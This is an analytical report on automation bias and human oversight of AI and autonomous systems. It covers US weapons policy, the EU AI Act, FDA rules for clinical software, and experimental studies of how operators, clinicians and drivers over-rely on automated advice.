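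Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made this process clearer without adding major new limits. It included a flowchart and set up a working group to guide projects through the process. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was partly meant as a "green light" for commanders and project managers, who could now see how to get a weapon approved.

### What the directive leaves unmeasured

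The department's 2012 directive listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended engagements, as a notice from the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. Yet neither that directive nor the 2023 one requires anyone to measure how often operators accept a wrong identification or reject a right one. Reviewers could approve a weapon because its crew passed a course, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had, and understood the screen.

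Supervised systems that defend staffed bases or ships against missiles or other objects are also generally exempt from the senior review, as long as they don't select people as targets. The exemption appears to cover the normal uses of Patriot and Aegis, which are the clearest cases of crews who had authority over a weapon and used that authority badly. There is a decent argument for exempting these weapons, since they are old, defensive and must act fast to be useful. They must still meet the directive's other requirements.

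Another gap concerns changes after approval. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially, but it does not list changes in the crew. The Army could halve a crew's training, or staff a battery with less experienced people as it did after the Gulf War, and neither change alone would trigger a review. The original approval would no longer be valid if it relied on a well-trained crew to catch the weapon's errors.

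The directive applies to weapons, but much military AI only recommends targets. If software picks out a building on a satellite image and an officer approves an ordinary airstrike on it, no autonomous weapon is involved, but the officer can over-rely on the software just as a Patriot crew can. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. A review would then cover the officer's reliance on the recommendation.

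It is also hard to know how well the department follows its existing rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Pentagon has said little publicly about which weapons have gone through the 3000.09 process.

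### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, requiring the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as faster adoption of AI systems that remain robust, steerable and controllable. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public standard.

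Annual reviews could be useful, because the directive had gone more than ten years with only occasional updates. If each review included data on crew errors from the past year's exercises and operations, officials could use it to revise the rules. But the memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could easily classify a test of operators as one.

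Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by AI targeting recommendations. He pointed out that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries after an accident. An enemy who knew this might try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

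Other rules are also changing. In January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and in the summer a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need only an update, though he thinks people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. This disagreement matters because a program that falls outside the definition is not subject to the senior review.

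### What a test of the crew could look like

An assessment could start with crews from ordinary units who have the training and experience that the service intends to provide. US law already defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Boeing's engineering simulator trials for the 737 MAX had no comparable standard.

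The crews would then work long shifts in a simulator, watching mostly friendly traffic. Examiners would occasionally plant a misidentification, such as a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile, a missile labelled as friendly, or a false track from radar interference. They would also need to simulate other problems that would occur at the same time, like broken communications or a second attack, because the MCAS crashes showed how much harder a fault is to recognise among other alarms. They should also test the battery together with its headquarters, since the F-18 pilot died because of a misunderstanding between the two.

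The examiners would record how often crews fired when the system had identified a target wrongly, how often they held fire when it was right, and how long each decision took. They would need to plant dozens of errors in the test even to show that crews miss fewer than 10% of them. Trust questionnaires such as TOAST could help explain the results but not replace them.

The examiners could learn a lot by running the same scenarios in semi-automatic and automatic modes, with a different but similar crew for each. If crews hit just as many friendly aircraft when they have to authorise each shot, the authorisation adds little but delay. If they hit fewer, the examiners can weigh the friendly aircraft saved against the missiles that got through.

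Some of this is already required or happens in practice:

| Part of the assessment | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Realistic operational tests of the weapon | Required |
| Typical users as test crews | Required in operational testing, though no rule sets a standard for time pressure |
| Misidentifications in training | Practised by Patriot crews since 2003 |
| Planted misidentifications with a pass mark | Proposed; no public requirement |
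| Separate override rates for right and wrong identifications | Proposed; no public requirement |
| Certification of crews | Practised, but Patriot's certification before 2003 rewarded rote drills |
| Retesting the weapon after updates | Required |
| Retesting crews after updates or staffing changes | Proposed; no public requirement |

Patriot's record since 2003 gives some reason to think these tests would find real problems. The Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. He also said the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

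The Army had found a recurring crew error but kept fielding upgrades. Hawley blames the way the Pentagon develops weapons, with most serious evaluation happening just before a milestone, when the design is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to change it. A test of the crew needs a pass mark that officials set in advance, and it needs to come early enough for them to act on a failure.

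No simulator can fully reproduce combat. Crews in a test know that no real aircraft will be shot down, so they may take more or less care than they would in a war. An enemy will also look for errors the examiners did not think of. Armed forces therefore have good reason to keep recording crews' decisions during operations, as far as security allows.

### Certification in Britain and before the contract

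The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), usually called JSP 936, covers the ministry's AI in general, including both weapons and software that recommends targets. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. One of its principles is that the relevant people must appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and that designers must build in ways for them to do so.

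JSP 936 goes further than the American directive in covering a system's whole life, and it does not depend on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Its main weakness, which the directive shares, is that it sets no limit on how often an operator may accept a wrong output. A project can therefore document its approach to human oversight thoroughly without showing that the oversight works.

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed moving the check even earlier. Congress would require a military AI system to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the government awards a contract. The maker would also have to supply a document listing the system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

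Documenting gaps in a system's training data could warn users before they rely on it in the wrong place. ARI gives the example of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images. Maven had been trained mainly on images of the Middle East, and it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until it had images from there.

Early certification would also address Hawley's complaint about late testing. But a system without a contract has no trained crew, no doctrine and often no finished interface, and Hawley admits that specialists are better at preventing human errors once a prototype exists. The government could certify the software before the contract, test crews on the prototype and make fielding depend on the result. ARI's standards cover the software certification much better than the crew tests or the fielding decision.

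ARI also wants a law that gives a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exclude defensive systems that have to react at once. ARI bases the five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of drivers, and concludes that people need about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation and benefit from more time, up to about seven seconds.

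The Patriot shootdowns, which ARI relies on, are poor evidence for this proposal. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds and cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, but that report contains no such figure, and the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If a crew trained to trust the system made the wrong decision with about a minute to decide, five seconds would not have saved the Tornado. The exclusion for defensive systems would probably have exempted Patriot anyway.

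A minimum delay may still be worth requiring for other weapons. Nobody can check a target in half a second, so a rule could at least prevent a maker from claiming human supervision where none is possible. ARI itself calls the delay a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee.

### The case for moving faster

Requiring human checks can cause a force to lose a battle. If 24 missiles arrive within a minute and one operator spends five seconds on each, the operator can check only 12. The other 12 either hit something or are met by interceptors fired without a human check. If the law let the five-second windows overlap, the operator could give each missile only two and a half seconds of attention, which is below ARI's own minimum.

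Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts this argument. He says that operators who under-trust the automation in a mass attack may not let it act freely enough. The military also overcorrected after the F-18 shootdown. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

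Another reason for autonomy is that an enemy who jams the link between a drone and its operator can disable any weapon that has to wait for approval. ARI calls this the strongest operational argument for removing people from the decision, but notes that autonomy also removes them when they could do the most to stop an error.

Slow approval is dangerous too, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that would have protected them. Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat was changing so quickly. A further memo in November targeted the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

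These arguments are strong against requiring a person to approve every shot, but much weaker against testing crews. A simulator trial takes place before the battle, so it doesn't delay an engagement. It can even support automation, if it shows that crews who intervene in a mass attack do more harm than good. A trial might delay fielding by weeks or months, which could be too long in an emergency. The Pentagon could then field the weapon under a waiver, restrict it to situations where nearly everything approaching is hostile, and test the crews while they use it.

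How far crews can rely on an autonomous weapon also depends on what else is flying nearby. A counter-drone weapon that defends a front-line position at night may face almost nothing but enemy drones. The same weapon at an air base where helicopters land all day is in a situation closer to Patriot's in 2003. A single fast approval for both uses would save time but would assume that crews can rely on the weapon equally in both places.

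### Geneva and the new command

International rules may eventually cover operators in more detail. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

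Earlier drafts in these talks referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as hard to test as the American phrase. A treaty could require each state to measure its crews' errors before fielding a weapon and again after major changes. It couldn't realistically set one miss rate for every weapon, and no state would publish its crews' weaknesses for an enemy to read. States could keep the results secret, but others would then have to trust that the measurements had been made.

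The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

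The command could make over-reliance worse if its leaders judge success by how many systems they field. But because it specialises in autonomous weapons, it could also help reduce over-reliance by pushing for common crew tests across the services and for keeping skilled operators in their jobs longer. Patriot and Aegis crews learned different habits because each service wrote its own training and doctrine, and Patriot operators kept leaving just as they were getting good.

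## What do AI and medical-device laws require of human overseers?

Unlike the American weapons directive, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. It requires makers of high-risk AI to help the people who oversee it stay aware of the bias, but it doesn't require anyone to find out how often those people accept wrong outputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers automation bias when deciding which medical software it needs to regulate.

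The AI Act, which excludes purely military systems, treats AI as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification, or if it falls under a product law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The "provider" develops the system and puts it on the market, while the "deployer", such as a hospital, employer or government office, uses it.

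### Article 14, clause by clause

As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

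Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column suggests how an examiner could test each one, since the Act contains no such tests.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Share of planted malfunctions they notice |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system informs or recommends a human decision | Share of wrong recommendations they accept |
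| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Whether they can explain what a given score means |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override it | Share of wrong outputs they override, and what it costs them at work |
| 4(e) | Stop the system safely | Time to stop it, and the state it ends up in |

Providers have some latitude because they must enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 4 also has no clause about under-reliance. A system whose users constantly override good advice could satisfy 4(d), although a regulator might argue that it fails the general aim of reducing risks to health.

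Paragraph 5 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If both defer to the same confidence score on the screen, the figure could be close to 20%. The law can also exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can get someone detained, from the two-person rule if the rule would be disproportionate.

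### The deployer's half of the job

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. They may otherwise organise their own staff as they like.

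Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of labour is poorly matched to the causes of automation bias. The clause on automation bias applies to the provider, but much of the problem arises from the context in which people use the system. Suppose a hospital buys software whose output takes radiologists five minutes per scan to check properly, but gives them only two minutes. The provider may never learn of this. The hospital may have breached its duty to give overseers "necessary support", but that duty doesn't mention automation bias or workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why lawmakers singled out this one cognitive bias.

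The EU has weakened a duty that applies to AI of every risk level. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help their staff develop that literacy, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty burdened small firms too heavily.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

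- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2030 that has never had to comply with Article 14. This exemption gives providers a reason to launch early, and perhaps to avoid redesigning an interface that people over-trust.

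Medical devices remain directly subject to the Act, though the Commission may now lift requirements that duplicate equally protective ones in medical-device law. Cars and aircraft come under a different part of Annex I, so the oversight requirements will apply to them only through their own sector's rules. Among Annex III uses, independent assessors examine systems before sale only for biometrics. Other providers assess their own systems, much as American carmakers do.

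The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU has officially adopted a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. If the standard for human oversight required only a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, authorities would find it hard to demand more.

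That standard is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the German edition, dated September 2026. A standard for providers' quality management is further along; voting closed in June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Meanwhile, providers can consult national guidance, such as the Article 14 guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to speed up their AI work. A draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and any comments wait for the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the oversight standard takes this route, a psychologist who correctly points out that it contains no test of behaviour could still wait years for a correction. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman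 asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How could anyone prove compliance?

Awareness of automation bias is easy to document, since a provider can show that it put a warning on the screen and a deployer can show that its staff passed a quiz. But a radiologist can define automation bias correctly and still accept a wrong AI reading an hour later. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should require awareness instead of regulating the risk directly. They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI.

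To punish over-reliance in a single case, an authority would have to prove causation by showing that the overseer would have decided correctly without the AI, and nobody can rerun the decision. A patient or rejected job applicant who sues would face the same problem. The evidence can be much better across many cases. An authority could ask for the results of tests with planted errors, or for a comparison of decisions that staff made before and after seeing the system's advice.

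The logs might help, but keeping them for six months is often not enough. A cancer that a doctor and an AI both missed at screening may not show up for a year or more, and by then the record of who accepted which AI output may be gone. In hiring, nobody finds out how most rejected applicants would have performed.

Logs are more useful for showing that oversight was impossible. If one official approved 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, each got at most 72 seconds on average. An authority can compare that with how long a proper check takes, without having to determine what the official was thinking.

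Many deployers seem unprepared to meet these requirements. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams typically point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned competent overseers. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has time to do it or whether a manager would tolerate a delay.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a more demanding record, in which every consequential choice comes with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. Counting approvals can't distinguish oversight from rubber-stamping, because someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve it. For a loan, the condition might be "I would have refused if the income had not been verified". A third party can check whether the income was verified and whether similar applications without verified income were refused.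 People can invent a condition afterwards, but it might fail these checks, whereas a bare approval gives a reviewer nothing to test. Lumbroso supports the idea with his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

### Can oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government can answer any objection by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor can also blame that human when something goes wrong.

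Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. The human overseer would not count as a safeguard until the agency had evidence that the oversight works.

There is also good evidence that human oversight can work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had their own information about each case and the authority to act on it, so a requirement for human oversight was meaningful there.

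This result shows that Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never catch errors. But the hotline's wrong scores came from a glitch, and staff could compare them with what they knew of the family. Errors may be much harder to catch when a model has learned a plausible but false pattern from its training data.

Giving people authority to override a system can also introduce new errors. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges given the same risk score used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and economists found the pattern only later, when they analysed many cases together.

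The reply to Green is therefore that oversight can work, but only where people have time, independent information and real authority. Article 26 covers authority and perhaps time, and Article 14 covers some of the information. But someone still has to check that a particular workplace meets these conditions, which is most of what Green was asking for.

### How the FDA tests people with devices

The FDA has long expected makers of medical devices to test them with users. In its main guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), it tells makers to identify critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, and then watch representative users carry them out in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients at home, and excluding the maker's own employees. Tesla's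 study of where drivers looked during lane changes would not have met that last condition, because it used the company's engineering staff.

A test with fifteen people is enough to find a badly placed button, but it reveals little about rare lapses. If each person faced one planted fault and all fifteen caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. The FDA wants the maker to explain why each mistake happened and whether a better design would prevent it. It doesn't treat these tests as statistical proof.

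This approach is better at catching errors in operating a device than errors of trust, because over-reliance shows up only if the device gives a wrong output during the test. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA has also recommended studies that compare clinicians' performance with and without the software. These studies include the software's real mistakes, so they measure its net effect. But an average improvement can hide patients whom doctors misdiagnosed with the software and would have diagnosed correctly without it.

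### When software escapes the FDA

Some medical software never reaches these tests. In 2016 Congress exempted certain "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
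3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients, and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is about over-reliance. The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion and still counts as a medical device. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may go unregulated, but the FDA will oversee one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

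The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. In a town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials explained that the test for urgency used to be part of criterion 3 and now belongs only to criterion 4. This is tidier because reviewing a recommendation requires enough time to check it. Urgent software still counts as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still supports its account of automation bias with a single source, from 2004.

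A more important change affects software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails criterion 3, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the agency's examples is a program that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

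Doctors may well prefer a single diagnosis to a list padded with implausible ones. But the software will sometimes wrongly rate the alternatives as improbable. The doctor then has no prompt to consider them, just when a list would have been most useful.

Makers can support their claim to meet criterion 4 largely through labelling and design. The FDA recommends that they describe the software's intended use, its data, how they validated it and what information is missing for a given patient. It says they "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. A maker could therefore avoid regulation by assuming that doctors will check the software's reasoning, without measuring whether they do. Boeing similarly gave MCAS a lower hazard rating because of an assumption about pilots.

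### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when doctors have time to check. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

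| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Members of that group would presumably count as competent overseers under Article 26. Ignorance doesn't easily explain the results, because all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right.

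The table overstates how many errors the suggestions caused. Radiologists often disagree about these ratings, so some of the mistakes would have happened anyway, and because every image came with a suggestion, the table can't show how many. But the study may understate the problem in practice, because its suggestions were wrong far more often than a good commercial system's would be, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

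In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct initial assessment.

The effect therefore persists, though the 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography figures because it counts only correct judgements that the AI overturned. Pathologists did better on average with this AI, so forbidding it because of the 7% would have been a mistake.

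Rosbach and colleagues also put the experts under time pressure. This did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, as people relied more heavily on the wrong advice. That gives some support to the FDA's rule about urgent software, although an online experiment with 28 people can't settle the matter. The results also suggest that having time to check is not enough, because the experts abandoned correct assessments about as often without time pressure.

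## Does training prevent over-reliance?

The EU's AI Act, the Pentagon's weapons directive and the rules for airline pilots all require operator training, but "training" can mean four different things.

| Kind of training | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the system's limits | Correct what the operator believes | A quiz before first use |
| Practice with the system | Build skill and a sense of what normal operation looks like | A supervised drive, or simply months of use |
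| Exposure to failures | Make the operator check more | Planted faults in a simulator |
| Recurrent checks that can remove a licence | Keep skills fresh and take poor performers off the job | Airline pilots' simulator checks |

Everyday use can work against training. Motorists get most of their practice on journeys where nothing goes wrong, and may conclude that nothing will. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Experts were susceptible as well as novices. Training can still help, though, as exposure to failures has reduced some errors.

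### Letting trainees see the system fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about an automated aid's failures with letting them experience some. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and the researchers later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

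The students first learned to find and fix faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students and silently missed two of the ten for the other half.

The 100-minute test followed immediately. The aid got the first nine faults right, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

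| Error | Students who had only the warning | Students who had also seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 74% across both groups | 74% across both groups |

The warning alone had very little effect. After one real failure, the students who had only been warned learned about as much as the others had from training, so the training mainly let students learn the lesson before they were on the job. That matters a lot for drivers, because the first hazard their system fails to flag may be a stationary lorry.

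Students also learned to guard only against the kind of failure they had seen. Those who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but they trusted its diagnoses as much as the other students did. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely between alarms. A course therefore has to include failures of each function that the operator supervises. Even that may not be enough for diagnoses, because a fifth of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to refute it.

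The percentages come from about ten students in each group, who were tested on the same day as the training. The experiment therefore can't show what a plant operator would remember after six uneventful months. The system also failed on three of 14 faults, a much worse record than any certified system should have, so the students were regularly reminded that it could fail.

Experiencing failures in training may also make people trust an aid too little. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing an aid's failures affects people more than experiencing its reliable operation. This helps explain how two failures could change the students' behaviour so much. But someone who has just seen an aid miss two faults in ten may distrust one that misses two in 10,000. Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often their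 students rejected correct diagnoses, so their experiment provides little evidence about under-reliance.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked at general knowledge of AI instead. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They also scored each person's "AI background" based on quiz answers, exposure to news and talk about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications.

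Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. If the comparison holds, a short course could make complete novices more prone to over-reliance.

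The curve is weak evidence for that, though. It combines switches to correct advice with switches to wrong advice, so the drop at the top could partly be under-reliance. Nobody assigned participants to learn about AI, and people who choose to learn about it differ in other ways. Most importantly, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may not have been bias.

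Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary members of the public could stand in for the junior military staff who would do this job. A later study gives some reason to doubt it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, against 23% for the civilians. (The paper also gives lower figures, 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar.)

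West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this teaching probably helped but say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets had less reason to want advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the civilians. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, in 2025, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

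The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. A good course should teach operators to consider how well a system has been tested, as the cadets did. But the researchers had decided at random which recommendations were correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The safety of operators who have learned to rely on test results depends on whether those results are reported honestly.

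*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation study, cites work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they also get training in AI literacy. Such training may reduce under-reliance, but this doesn't show that trained doctors are better at resisting wrong advice. A course that makes doctors use a good system more could raise both their average score and their over-reliance. Over-reliance may be harder to prevent with chatbots than with older software, because their fluent prose can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

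To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of doctors and then show all of them both correct and wrong advice. A trial that trains every doctor and varies only the advice can show that trained doctors still make mistakes, but not whether they would have made more without the training.

### What the drivers in fatal crashes knew

The two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated give reason to doubt that a better manual would fix over-reliance. The driver in San Antonio had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. When he spoke to Ford after the crash, he showed that he knew how the car's hands-free system worked. The NTSB concluded that lack of familiarity played no part in either crash, or in the partial-automation crashes it had investigated earlier.

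The conclusion is firmer for the San Antonio crash than for the one in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, and the NTSB obtained no information about how well she knew the system. It inferred over-reliance partly from how she had apparently held her phone, in line with the road ahead, where looking at it would not trigger a warning from the car's camera. This suggests she understood the system rather well, though she may just have found that position comfortable.

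There were also only six crashes, these two and four earlier ones involving Teslas. By the same formula used for planted faults, if none of the six involved unfamiliarity with the system, the true share of crashes that do could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, even if the six were a random sample. They weren't, because the NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate. So unfamiliarity may well contribute to other crashes, but the San Antonio crash does show that a driver can understand the system and still over-rely on it.

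The NTSB attributes this to drivers' experience with the system. A manual or a dealer's demonstration gives drivers an initial idea of what the system can do. They then revise that idea as they use it and learn that it works well on, for example, a straight road with little traffic.

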